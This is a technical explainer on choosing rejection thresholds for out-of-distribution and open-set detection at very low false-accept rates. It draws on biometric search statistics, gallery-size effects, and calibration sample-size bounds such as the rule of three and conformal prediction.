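# Setting rejection thresholds for out-of-distribution inputs at very low false-accept rates

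## What is thresholded, and what is a false accept?

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might assign a photograph to a species, a fingerprint to an employee, or a passage of text to the language model that produced it. In use, it also receives inputs that belong to no class on the list, such as a species missing from the training data or a stranger's fingerprint. Unless it can reject these inputs, it gives each one the label of whichever class fits best. Researchers call the task of detecting them open-set recognition or out-of-distribution detection. Most methods compute a score that tends to be high for the kinds of input the system was built for, and reject the input if its score is below a threshold.

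Inputs that belong to a listed class or identity are *known*; all others are *unknown*, or out-of-distribution. Choosing the threshold is fairly easy if the operator tolerates accepting one unknown input in twenty. It is much harder when the limit is one in ten thousand or one in a million, because a data set of ordinary size then contains few or no such errors.

### The accept rule

Let s₁(x), …, sₙ(x) be the scores that n classes give to an input x. The *maximum score* is the highest of them, S(x) = max{s₁(x), …, sₙ(x)}. With a *rejection threshold* t, the rule is:

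- accept x if S(x) ≥ t;
- reject x as unknown if S(x) < t.

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) gives the rule in this form. Some papers flip the sign so that a high score means "unknown", but the rule is equivalent.

The maximum can be taken over different things, in the simplest case class scores. A neural classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection from Semantic Similarity Scores* (Rafiee, Gholamipoor and Kollmann, 2020) describes the standard baseline, which rejects an input if its largest softmax probability falls below a threshold. With ten classes, this probability lies between 0.1 and 1. Rounding can make it exactly 1 for many inputs, and if the threshold is also 1, the rule accepts either all of those inputs or none, depending on whether it accepts at equality.

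In biometrics, the maximum is taken over a *gallery*, the stored references of everyone enrolled. The system compares a query (a *probe*) with every entry and keeps the best match. Embedding-based retrieval works the same way. A network turns each item into a vector, and the score is the similarity between the query's vector and a stored one. Rafiee and colleagues apply the idea to unlabelled data by treating every training example as its own class, which in effect makes the training set the gallery.

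When a long input is scored in parts, the threshold may apply to the highest score from any part. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether any of twenty known language models wrote part of a report. The analyst cuts the report into a hundred passages, scores each passage against each model and keeps the highest of the 2,000 scores. If a single passage happens to resemble one model's writing closely enough to pass the threshold, the whole report is accepted. At a fixed threshold, the false-accept rate rises with the number of comparisons, because each one gives an unknown input another chance to score high.

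### Two errors, and the data that fix them

The *false-accept rate* is the share of unknown queries whose maximum score reaches the threshold. The *false-reject rate* is the share of known queries whose maximum score falls short of it:

- false-accept rate at t = P(S(x) ≥ t, given that x is unknown);
- false-reject rate at t = P(S(x) < t, given that x is known).

Raising the threshold t lowers the false-accept rate and raises the false-reject rate. Neither rate includes known inputs that the system accepts under the wrong label, so open-set papers often add a correct classification rate, which requires both acceptance and the right label. Biometric evaluators count wrong labels as misses. *Open-Set Biometrics* (Su, Kim and colleagues, 2024) explains that an enrolled person is missed if their own reference scores below the threshold or if too many other people's references outrank it. This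 *false negative identification rate* (FNIR) is therefore at least as high as the false-reject rate. The *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) is the false-accept rate of a search through the whole gallery. It differs from the *false match rate* (FMR), which is calculated over single comparisons between two different people.

Each error rate depends on only one population. The false-accept rate depends on the scores of unknown inputs, not on the scores of known inputs or the proportion of unknown inputs in the traffic. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) note in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* that the lowest threshold satisfying a limit on false accepts therefore changes only when the unknown inputs change, not when the known data or the mix does.

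The false-accept rate has to be measured on unknown inputs, but Vishwakarma and colleagues note that the kinds that will appear in deployment are missing beforehand, while known data are usually plentiful. The common practice is to set the threshold where 95% of known inputs pass, which fixes the false-reject rate but leaves the false-accept rate uncontrolled. They report that the false-accept rate was between 60% and 96% in results from OpenOOD, a standard collection of test sets. More known data would not have revealed or corrected this, and the rate can change if different unknown inputs arrive, even when the known data stay the same.

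Biometric evaluators instead set the threshold using people who are not in the gallery. They collect probes from these people, take the maximum score of each probe, and place the threshold at a chosen percentile of those maxima. Su and colleagues illustrate this with three such probes and a threshold of 0.75, which lets one of the three through, for an FPIR of 33%. This method leaves the false-reject rate uncontrolled, and it can be high. At an FPIR of 1%, GaitBase, a model that recognises people by their walk, missed 86% of enrolled people on test data. But the operator can control false accepts, which the threshold exists to prevent, provided that the strangers sampled resemble those who appear later.

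### FPR95, and two meanings of "false positive"

Most benchmark papers on out-of-distribution detection report FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. It is the share of unknown test inputs whose scores reach the threshold that 95% of known test inputs reach. FPR95 is thus the false-accept rate when the false-reject rate is 5%.

An FPR95 is measured at a threshold set on the test data, which a deployed system would not have. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), on identifying radio transmitters by their signals, is unusually careful about this. It reports an FPR90 at a threshold fitted to the test scores of known transmitters, and separately a "false acceptance rate" at the threshold the system would use, which comes from earlier validation data.

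The meaning of FPR95 also depends on which inputs count as positive. *In or Out?* and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) count known inputs as positive, so FPR95 is a false-accept rate. Anomaly detection uses the opposite convention, because the alarm is the positive event. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, count unknown inputs as positive, so their false positive is a known input that the system wrongly flags. *AnomalyClaw* (2026), on finding visual defects, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), on detecting anomalies in reinforcement learning, do the same. In these papers, "FPR at 95% TPR" is the false-*reject* rate at a false-accept rate of 5%, whereas under the first convention it is the false-accept rate at a false-reject rate of 5%.

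Some papers mix the two conventions. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, treats unknown inputs as positive but measures FPR@95 at the threshold where the system classifies 95% of the known data correctly. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives formulas for both quantities. Without a formula, readers have to work out which inputs set the threshold and which were then counted.

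### Why one in a hundred is not strict

A service that receives ten million unknown queries a day would accept 1,000 of them at a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000, and 10 at a rate of 1 in a million.

How much 1,000 false accepts matter depends on how many known queries the system accepts. If the same service sees 1,000 known queries a day and accepts 900, more than half of everything it accepts is wrong at the laxer rate, and about one in ninety at the stricter rate. An airport watch list has a similar imbalance, since nearly everyone who walks past the camera is not on it. Vishwakarma and colleagues use a limit of 5% as their example for medical diagnosis. That limit would mean half a million false accepts a day in the same service, but it may be reasonable in a clinic, where the volume is small and an expert reads the rejected scans.

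Some developers state rates in the strict range. According to Apple, the probability that a random person could unlock someone else's device is less than 1 in 1 million with Face ID (face recognition) or Optic ID (iris recognition), and less than 1 in 50,000 with Touch ID (fingerprint recognition). The Touch ID figure rises to as much as 1 in 10,000 when the owner enrols five fingers, because a stranger's finger needs to match only one of them, as when a threshold is applied to the maximum of several scores.

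Independent testers of large searches use less strict thresholds. The US standards agency NIST publishes results, updated in May 2026, for iris searches among 500,000 enrolled people at false-positive identification rates (FPIR) of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Moving to the stricter rate raises the share of enrolled people who are missed only from 0.51% to 0.61% when both eyes are used, but from 1.2% to 11.3% with a single eye. The size of the increase depends on how far the highest scores from unknown people extend into the range of scores from known people, and it is hard to predict from the result at 1 in 100.

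Current benchmarks for open-set and out-of-distribution detection involve much higher false-accept rates. *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. (Its score is a ratio of sums over labels rather than a maximum, but the accept rule is the same.) With the 1,000 classes of the photo collection ImageNet as known inputs, the method has an average FPR95 of 6.72% over four sets of unknown images, compared with 14.04% for the best earlier method in the paper's comparison. On OpenOOD, its FPR95 is 12.99% for "far" unknowns, such as textures, and 57.88% for "near" ones, which resemble the known classes. These figures are, if anything, optimistic, because the method adapts to suspected unknowns as they arrive in the test stream. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 60.90% on NINCO, one of the near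 sets.

Some reported false-accept rates are much lower. With dishes from the collection Food-101 as the known classes, Yang and colleagues reach an average of 0.06%, and *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reports 0.00% for handwritten digits given to a classifier of small colour photographs. In such cases the unknown inputs look nothing like the known ones, and few deployments can count on that. Rates can also be very high. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) tests classifiers of brain recordings. At thresholds that preserve 95% of their ordinary accuracy, the classifiers accept 85% to 87% of unknown seizure types. The underlying classifiers are only moderately accurate, which limits any score built on them.

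The table converts these rates into false accepts per ten million unknown queries.

| Setting | Unknowns accepted | Per ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, Face ID (stated limit) | under 1 in 1,000,000 | under 10 |
| Apple, Touch ID (stated limit) | under 1 in 50,000 | under 200 |
| NIST, iris search, stricter setting | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues, Food-101 | 0.06% | 6,000 |
| Yang and colleagues, ImageNet, four sets | 6.72% | 672,000 |
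| Yang and colleagues, ImageNet, near unknowns | 57.88% | 5,788,000 |
| *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, better of two scores | 85.0% | 8,500,000 |

The comparison is not quite fair to the benchmarks, because Apple and NIST start from a false-accept rate, while the other rows show the rate that results when the system must accept nearly all known inputs. Any of these systems could reach 1 in 10,000 with a high enough threshold, but papers rarely report what share of known inputs the system would still accept at such low rates. *SmoothOperator* (2026), on telling apart similar classes of image, uses a false-accept rate of 5% as its strict setting. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026) goes down to 1 in 1,000, which is still a thousand times Apple's figure for Face ID.

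### AUROC and the extreme tail

The other standard metric, often the most prominently reported, is AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one, counting ties as half. It is also the area under the curve that plots the share of known inputs accepted against the false-accept rate for every possible threshold t.

AUROC barely reflects performance at very low false-accept rates. The region under the curve at false-accept rates below 1 in 10,000 is a strip 0.0001 wide and at most 1 high, so it adds at most 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points, to the area. Two detectors could have the same curve outside that strip even if, at a rate just under 1 in 10,000, one accepts every known input and the other accepts none. Their AUROCs would differ by at most one unit in the last digit that Yang and colleagues print. For rates below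 1 in a million, the strip is a hundred times thinner.

A few bad inputs are enough to cause this gap. Suppose one in a thousand unknown inputs scores higher than every known input, and the rest score lower than every known input. AUROC is then 99.9%, but any threshold that brings the false-accept rate below 1 in 1,000 also rejects every known input.

AUROC and FPR95, the two standard figures, can rank methods differently even at ordinary error rates. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, an earlier method, AdaNeg, beats another, CSP, on AUROC (96.66% against 95.76%) but does worse on FPR95 (18.92% against 17.51%). *Open Horizons* (2025) tests several scores on CLIP features. Two of them have similar AUROCs, 87.7% and 87.5%, but the one with the higher AUROC has the worse FPR@95 (51.8% against 37.6%). It isn't fully clear from the paper which error its FPR@95 counts, but the gap exists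 on either reading.

Even when scores are normally distributed and well separated, a detector can reject many known inputs at very low false-accept rates. Vishwakarma and colleagues illustrate their method with known scores from a normal distribution with mean 4 and unknown scores from one with mean 0, both with standard deviation 1. By the usual formulas, this hypothetical detector has an AUROC of 99.8% and an FPR95 of 0.9%, much better than the ImageNet averages above. At a false-accept rate of 5%, it rejects 0.9% of known inputs. At 1 in 10,000, the threshold is 3.72 and it rejects 39%. At 1 in a million, the threshold is 4.75, above the average known score, and it rejects 77%.

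## How does a maximum over many comparisons change the error rate?

Apple's stated limit on the false-accept rate for Touch ID is five times higher with five enrolled fingers than with one, because a stranger's finger then has five chances to match. A stranger compared against a gallery of a million people has a million chances to match.

### The product formula

Suppose a system compares a stranger's query with N enrolled references, and each score reaches the threshold t with probability FMR, the false match rate at t. The system rejects the stranger only if all N scores fall below t. One score does so with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N do so with probability (1 − FMR)^N, and the false positive identification rate is

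FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N ≈ N × FMR.

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives both the exact formula and the approximation N × FMR. The approximation is accurate when N × FMR is far below 1. At N × FMR = 0.001 it is too high by about one part in 2,000, but at N × FMR = 1 it gives 100% where the exact formula gives 63%.

If a gallery holds a million people and the target is one false accept per 1,000 searches by strangers, the FMR has to be 0.001 / 1,000,000, or 1 in a billion. Tests of single comparisons usually use much higher FMRs. The default in NIST's one-to-one face tests is 1 in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. At that setting, the formula gives a false accept in 63% of strangers' searches of the million-person gallery.

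NIST's identification tests include an even larger gallery of 12 million people, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). Slides by the vendor ROC quote results from these tests at an FPIR of 0.003. To hold that rate with 12 million people enrolled, an algorithm that compares the input with each person separately would need an FMR of 1 in 4 billion.

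### How far the threshold moves

To keep the same false-accept rate per search, a gallery 1,000 times larger needs an FMR 1,000 times lower, but the threshold may rise only a little. The table gives the threshold in standard deviations above the mean score for unknown inputs, assuming those scores are independent and normally distributed, with a target of one false accept per 1,000 searches.

The last column shows the resulting false rejects for one real set of scores. Colella and Goodman (2012), in *Analysis of Top-k Strategies for Open-Set Speaker Identification Applications*, rescaled speaker-recognition scores so that impostors' scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. True speakers' scores then had a mean of 3.46 and a standard deviation of 1.21. The column assumes that both groups' scores are normally distributed.

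| Enrolled (N) | FMR needed | Threshold | True speakers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 4.75 | 86% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 6.00 | 98% |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 billion | 6.71 | 99.6% |

Going from a thousand to a million enrolled references raises the threshold by only 1.25 standard deviations, because the normal tail falls off steeply. The higher threshold still rejects most of the speakers who passed the lower one. Colella and Goodman conclude that a system needs one threshold for checking a claimed identity and another for searching a list.

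The last row is realistic, since NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) mentions galleries of up to 100 million for checks such as finding duplicate identity documents. Large galleries degrade thresholding much more than ranking. In NIST's 2018 tests for that report, the best algorithms nearly always ranked the right person first among 12 million, but for at least 5% of images the top score was too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one.

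A steep tail also makes the FMR sensitive to small estimation errors. If the true standard deviation is 5% larger than the estimate, a threshold meant to be 6.00 standard deviations from the mean is actually at 5.71, and the FMR is more than five times the target. If the scores were exponentially distributed instead, going from a thousand to a million references would raise the threshold by half, from 13.8 to 20.7 times the mean score. Colella and Goodman's data contain about 22,000 impostor trials, too few to show which tail shape holds at 1 in a million.

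### When the comparisons depend on one another

Real galleries contain similar entries, such as siblings, repeated photographs of one person or, in model attribution, two versions of the same language model. A query that scores high against one entry will probably also score high against entries similar to it.

The *union bound* allows for this. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If FMRⱼ is the chance that a random unknown query matches entry j, then

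FPIR ≤ FMR₁ + FMR₂ + … + FMR_N.

Every falsely accepted query has at least one false match, so the share of queries falsely accepted cannot exceed the average number of false matches per query. That average equals the sum of the individual comparisons' false match rates (FMRs), whether or not the comparisons are independent.

The product formula does not hold when comparisons are dependent. If all million entries were copies of one photograph, every query would get the same score from each, and the FPIR would equal the FMR of 1 in a billion, whereas the formula gives 1 in 1,000. At the opposite extreme, no query can match more than one entry, and the FPIR equals the sum of the FMRs for the individual entries. This is the case for softmax scores at any threshold above 0.5. The scores add up to one, so two classes cannot both pass, and the false-accept rate is exactly the sum of the rates for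 the separate classes.

At strict error rates, that upper extreme is almost the same as the product formula. When the FMRs sum to 0.001, the two differ by one part in 2,000. Dependence can therefore make a threshold from the product formula needlessly high, but only errors in the FMRs can push the false-accept rate noticeably above the target.

Researchers sometimes describe the effect of dependence by an *effective N*, the number of independent comparisons that would produce the observed FPIR. At strict rates, it is roughly FPIR / FMR. Suppose the million entries are 250,000 people with four nearly identical photographs each. The effective N is then close to 250,000, so the FMR can be as high as 4 in a billion. For normal scores, this lowers the threshold from 6.00 to 5.77, so ignoring the duplicates would set it 0.23 standard deviations too high.

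However, a gallery's effective N depends on the threshold. For normally distributed scores that are not perfectly correlated, two entries become less likely to pass together as the threshold rises, and effective N approaches N. An estimate made at a lax threshold, where false matches are common enough to count, can therefore be too low at a strict one.

Iris recognition provides a measured example. The software turns each iris into a string of bits, scores a pair by the share of bits that disagree (the Hamming distance), and accepts the pair as a match if the score is *below* the threshold. Because people tilt their heads, it compares each pair at seven rotations and keeps the lowest score. Daugman (2005), in *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, analysed 632,500 irises from a border-control database in the United Arab Emirates. Keeping the lowest of seven scores reduced the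 average distance between different irises from 0.499 to 0.456. With the reported standard deviation of 0.034, the lowest of seven independent, normally distributed scores would average 0.453, and the lowest of six would average 0.456. The seven rotations were therefore equivalent to about six independent comparisons, at least in the middle of the distribution.

Correlation between the bits within a score widens the score distribution and raises the FMR, whereas correlation between entries reduces their effective number and lowers the FPIR. A typical comparison uses 911 bits, but neighbouring bits are correlated, and the standard deviation of 0.034 is twice what 911 independent coin tosses would produce. On an earlier set of 2.3 million pairs, Daugman and Downing (2001), in *Epigenetic randomness, complexity and singularity of human iris patterns*, found that the scores varied as if each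 comparison had only 244 independent bits.

### When some queries match more easily

An average FMR can hide large differences between people. Suppose 1% of strangers match a random entry with probability 1 in 10 million and the rest never match anyone. The average FMR is 1 in a billion, and the FPIR for a million entries is just under the target of 1 in 1,000. But each stranger in the unlucky 1% faces a false accept in almost one search out of ten. If the calibration set happens to contain few such people, the estimated FMR will be too low, and neither formula will reveal it. (Entries that attract many queries, known as hubs, cause a similar problem.)

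Daugman and Downing (2015), in *Searching for doppelgängers*, measured how much the false match rate (FMR) varies between irises. They compared each of 250,000 irises with thousands of others and calculated its individual FMR. This was more than twice the common rate for 12% of irises, more than five times for 0.57%, and more than ten times for 0.0036%. They conclude that one distribution fits nearly everybody.

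That holds at the distance threshold they used, 0.37, where the common FMR is about 1 in 1,300. They chose it so that each iris would have some false matches to count, but typical irises had only around ten, so part of the spread is chance. However, searches of large databases use thresholds much further out in the tail, where a small shift in someone's average score changes their FMR by a larger factor.

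Faces vary more systematically, by age, sex and country of birth. NIST handles this by splitting the gallery into demographic groups. If nⱼ people from group j are enrolled, and FMRᵢⱼ is the rate at which someone from group i falsely matches someone from group j, then a searcher from group i has

FPIRᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − FMRᵢⱼ)^nⱼ ≈ Σⱼ FMRᵢⱼ × nⱼ.

Suppose the false match rate (FMR) is 1 in a billion within group A, 20 in a billion within group B, and 0.1 in a billion between the groups. The gallery always holds a million people.

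| Gallery | FPIR for a stranger from A | FPIR for a stranger from B |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 from A, 100,000 from B | 0.09% | 0.21% |
| 500,000 from A, 500,000 from B | 0.06% | 1.0% |

The size of the gallery has not changed, but strangers from group B are now falsely accepted almost five times as often. The overall FPIR is the average of the group rates, weighted by the number of searches from each group.

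NIST describes two limiting cases. If the FMR is the same for every pair of groups, the sum is N × FMR, and the mix of groups enrolled does not matter. Most specialists believe this holds for fingerprints and irises. If false matches occur only within groups, a stranger's risk depends only on how many people from their own group are enrolled. Face recognition lies between these cases. For instance, NIST's tables show substantial rates of false matches between young males and young females. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* summarizes one-to-one error rates by age, sex and race, and was last updated in March 2025.

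A threshold tuned on one group sets the error rate for that group only. In one test, NIST set thresholds to give a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.003, 0.03 or 0.3 for white men, a choice it calls arbitrary.

### When the score depends on the gallery

Both formulas use an FMR measured on isolated pairs, which makes sense only if a pair's score doesn't depend on who else is enrolled. NIST reports that this is true of most face-search algorithms, but not of a significant minority. Most algorithms compare the query with each entry, sort the scores and return those above the threshold.

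NIST reports that the FPIR of an algorithm from SenseTime grows in proportion to the gallery size N, as the product formula (which NIST calls the binomial model) predicts, while the FPIR of one from NEC does not. Some algorithms keep the highest scores from unknown people so stable that the FPIR stays constant as the gallery grows, which also narrows the differences between demographic groups.

NIST tests the software as a black box and does not explain how developers achieve this. One plausible way is to subtract from each score the average of the query's other high scores. A face that resembles many enrolled people would then need a better match to pass the threshold than a distinctive face would. Whatever the method, a pairwise FMR provides little information about such a system, and NIST advises measuring its demographic effects by running actual searches. A softmax classifier's scores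 also depend on the other candidates, because adding a class changes the probability of every existing class.

### Setting the threshold from single comparisons

For systems that score each pair separately, an operator can measure the FMR at many thresholds and pick the one where it equals the target divided by N. In the classic treatment, *Probing the Uniqueness and Randomness of IrisCodes* (2006), Daugman's rule is to multiply the database size by the number of searches in a given period, then read from a table the threshold at which the risk over that many comparisons is acceptable.

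The table below gives some of the rates from his 2005 report. The last column applies them to the Emirates' border system, which made about 7.2 billion comparisons a day.

| Threshold (Hamming distance) | False match rate | False matches expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.317 | 1 in 1 million | 7,200 a day |
| 0.302 | 1 in 8 million | 900 a day |
| 0.282 | 1 in 284 million | 25 a day |
| 0.277 | 1 in 2.7 billion | 2.7 a day |
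| 0.262 | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in four weeks |
| 0.220 | 1 in 5,000 trillion (extrapolated) | 1 in 1,900 years |

As with normal scores, a modest change in the threshold offsets a very large increase in the number of comparisons. Unlike a limit on the false-accept rate, the rule controls the number of false matches over a period, so the threshold has to tighten when traffic grows. With a limit per search, the threshold depends only on the gallery.

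Searching a database for duplicates is more demanding because it compares everyone with everyone else, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons for N people. Daugman and Downing calculate that at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, at least one false match becomes more likely than not with 38 people. At an FMR of 1 in a billion, their formula gives about 37,000 people.

For a British identity-card scheme with 60 million people, and so 1,800 trillion pairs, Daugman recommends a threshold of 0.22 and expects no false matches. By his table, the expected number is 0.36, which means a 30% chance of at least one. The false-match rate itself is a larger source of uncertainty, because no two different irises in his 200 billion comparisons came closer than about 0.26. The rate at 0.22 comes from a binomial model fitted to the observed distances, and it is 25,000 times lower than one in 200 billion, the lowest rate that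 many comparisons could be expected to show.

Even an observed FMR may not hold for another data set. At a threshold of 0.28, NIST found 1 false match in 40 billion, according to Daugman and Downing. Daugman's table implies a rate at least fifteen times higher at the same threshold. Different software or cameras could explain the gap. So could people whom the Emirates had enrolled twice, since each pair of enrolments from the same person would count as a false match. Daugman and Downing had no images to check, and they say they cannot be certain how well the enrolment process avoided errors.

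### Setting the threshold from measured maxima

Biometric evaluators instead record the maximum score that each unknown query receives on the actual gallery, then set the threshold at a percentile of those maxima. For a target of 1 in 1,000, that is the 99.9th percentile. Su and colleagues call the distribution of these maxima the maximum-per-probe non-mated score distribution, where "non-mated" means that the person is not enrolled. NIST likewise estimates FPIR by running many searches for people who are absent from the gallery.

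This method does not assume that comparisons are independent, because similarities between entries, differences between groups and adjustments to the gallery all affect the measured maxima as they will in use. It does require the calibration queries to resemble the unknown queries that will arrive later. Extrapolation requires this too, and also requires the pairs used to measure the FMR to resemble the pairs that real searches will produce.

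Setting the threshold from every score in a search, rather than only the maximum, adds little precision. If 10,000 strangers each search a gallery of a million entries, ten of their maxima fall above the 99.9th percentile. The same searches produce ten billion single scores, of which about ten exceed a threshold with an FMR of 1 in a billion, so the threshold rests on about ten events either way. Single comparisons help more when strangers are scarce, because an operator can compare enrolled people with one another, and 141,000 people form about ten billion pairs.

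The measured threshold applies only to the gallery it was measured on. If that gallery grows from one million to two million similar people and the threshold stays the same, the FPIR roughly doubles. NIST's *Candidate list score magnitudes by sex and race* (2019) compares galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people and reports that the larger one tends to give higher scores because it contains more similar people. The increase need not be large, since for independent normal scores the median maximum would rise from 4.92 to 5.30 standard deviations between these two sizes. The annex plots only medians, so it does not show how far the extreme scores moved. Changes in a gallery's composition can matter as much as growth, as in the example with groups A and B.

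Updating the maxima when the gallery changes takes fairly little computation if the algorithm scores each pair separately. The operator stores the calibration queries with their maxima, compares them with only the new entries, and replaces a maximum if a new entry scores higher. After a deletion, the operator repeats the search only for queries whose best match was removed. If a pair's score also depends on the rest of the gallery, the operator has to repeat every search.

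In model attribution, N can change with every query. The 100-passage report from the earlier example yields 2,000 scores, and one of 1,000 passages would yield 20,000. To limit false accepts to one per 10,000 reports, the union bound gives a per-score rate of 5 in 100 million for the shorter report and 5 in a billion for the longer one. With normal scores, the thresholds would be 5.33 and 5.73. A single threshold taken from the maxima of short reports would produce too many false accepts on long ones, so the analyst should calibrate by length or let the threshold rise with it.

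An operator who has both pairwise comparison data and gallery search data can use one to check the other. Suppose N × FMR predicts an FPIR of 0.1%, but searches for strangers in the real gallery produce 0.3%, with enough searches to rule out chance. If the algorithm scores each pair separately, dependence between entries cannot be the cause, because the union bound makes N × FMR an upper limit on FPIR under any dependence. The measured FMR must be too low for these queries, perhaps because the test paired people at random while the real strangers come from the same region as the people enrolled. An FPIR well below the prediction is less worrying. It may mean that many entries resemble one another, in which case the operator can lower the threshold and reject fewer known people.

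## How much calibration data does a low error rate need if nothing is assumed about the tail?

Suppose an operator runs n unknown queries against the real gallery, records each query's maximum score and sets the rejection threshold just above the highest one. None of the n queries would pass, but the true false-accept rate is not zero. If the false-accept rate at some threshold is p and the queries are independent, all n queries score below that threshold with probability (1 − p)^n. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 queries, that probability is 37%. Zero false accepts in 10,000 queries is therefore weak evidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

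The methods below make no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but they still need calibration queries that resemble the later ones.

### Counting errors among independent queries

If the true false-accept rate is 1 in 10,000, the probability of seeing no false accepts falls to 5% at 29,956 independent queries. More generally, if n independent queries produce no false accepts, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, and for 99% confidence it becomes 4.6. Confirming a target of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 30,000 queries without a false accept, and a target of 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

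The *Clopper-Pearson bound* extends this to calibration runs with false accepts. After k false accepts in n queries, the 95% upper bound is the false-accept rate at which the probability of seeing k or fewer is 5%. One false accept in 30,000 queries gives an upper bound of 1.6 in 10,000.

These bounds apply to a threshold fixed before the test, but the same arithmetic works for a threshold chosen from the calibration scores themselves. Suppose the operator decides to let k of the n calibration queries pass, and puts t just above the (k+1)-th highest score. Statisticians call a score picked by its rank an *order statistic*. Let q be the ideal threshold, where the false-accept rate is exactly the target α. The chosen t is too low only if at most k of the n scores reach q. Each score does so with probability α, so

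P(true rate exceeds α) = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k),

where Bin(n, α) is the number of successes in n independent trials with success probability α. The shape of the score distribution has dropped out.

The operator then uses the largest k for which this probability is at most δ, the tolerated risk of a bad threshold. Khazem (2026) uses this rule as a baseline in *Identities, Not Pairs* and notes that it cannot accept any input unless (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, which is the rule of three again. The table gives the approximate number of queries for δ = 5%.

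| False accepts allowed in calibration (k) | Queries for 1 in 10,000 | Queries for 1 in a million | Average true rate, as a share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 3.0 million | 33% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 4.7 million | 42% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 17 million | 65% |
| 100 | 1.2 million | 118 million | 86% |

With only 30,000 queries, the operator has to set the threshold so strictly that the true false-accept rate averages a third of the target. The stricter threshold rejects more known inputs. In the earlier example with normal scores, where known inputs average four standard deviations above unknown ones, lowering the false-accept rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30,000 raises the threshold from 3.72 to 3.99 and the false-reject rate from 39% to just under 50%.

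The calculation also covers only one score function. If an operator tries ten, sets a threshold for each on the same queries and keeps the one that accepts the most known inputs, the risk may be as high as ten times δ.

The *Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm* applies the order-statistic rule to classifiers in general. Neyman-Pearson classification minimizes errors on one class while keeping errors on the other within a limit. The algorithm enforces that limit using held-out scores from the class whose errors are limited. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* uses the algorithm to rank features and describes it as finding thresholds for any scoring-based classifier.

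The algorithm cannot get below the floor set by the rule of three. Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, study problems such as cancer screening, where the strict limit applies to missed cases instead of accepted out-of-distribution inputs. They show that when the target α is far below 1/n, the algorithm falls back to the most extreme calibration score and can guarantee the target with a confidence of only about nα. With 1,000 calibration queries and a target of 1 in a million, that is 0.1%. In their own comparison, on data sets with 25 to 500 positive cases, they ran the algorithm at the smallest target for which it would clear anyone. They find the same problem in conformal risk control, which is related to the method described next, and fit the tail instead.

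### Guarantees that hold on average

*Split conformal calibration* can accept with a third of the data. It ranks each new query among the n calibration scores and accepts the query as known only if

(1 + number of calibration scores ≥ S(x)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If the new query is unknown and exchangeable with the calibration queries, its score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, so the probability of a false accept is at most α.

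With 9,999 calibration queries, the fraction can be as low as 1 in 10,000, but only when the new query outscores all of them. With 9,998, a target of 1 in 10,000 forces the rule to reject everything. A target of 1 in a million requires at least 999,999 queries. The guarantee still holds for smaller sets, because a rule that rejects every query makes no false accepts. *A critical perspective on finite sample conformal prediction theory in medical applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that these guarantees hold at any calibration size, but their practical use depends heavily on that size.

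With 9,999 queries, split conformal calibration sets the same threshold as the order-statistic rule with k = 0, just above the highest score. The probability that the true rate exceeds 1 in 10,000 is still (1 − 0.0001)^9,999, or 37%.

The two results are compatible because the conformal guarantee averages over calibration sets. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) explains that the true rate for a given calibration set is random and, for independent continuous scores, follows a known beta distribution. When t is just above the highest of 9,999 scores, that distribution has a mean of exactly 1 in 10,000 and a standard deviation of about the same size. About 39% of calibration sets give a rate below half the target, 13.5% give more than twice the target, and 5% give more than three times.

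More calibration data makes the true false-accept rate vary less around the target, but does not make it rare for the rate to exceed the target. With 999,999 calibration queries and a target of 1 in 10,000, the conformal rule lets 99 of the queries pass. The true rate then exceeds the target in 49% of calibration sets of that size, and its standard deviation is a tenth of the target.

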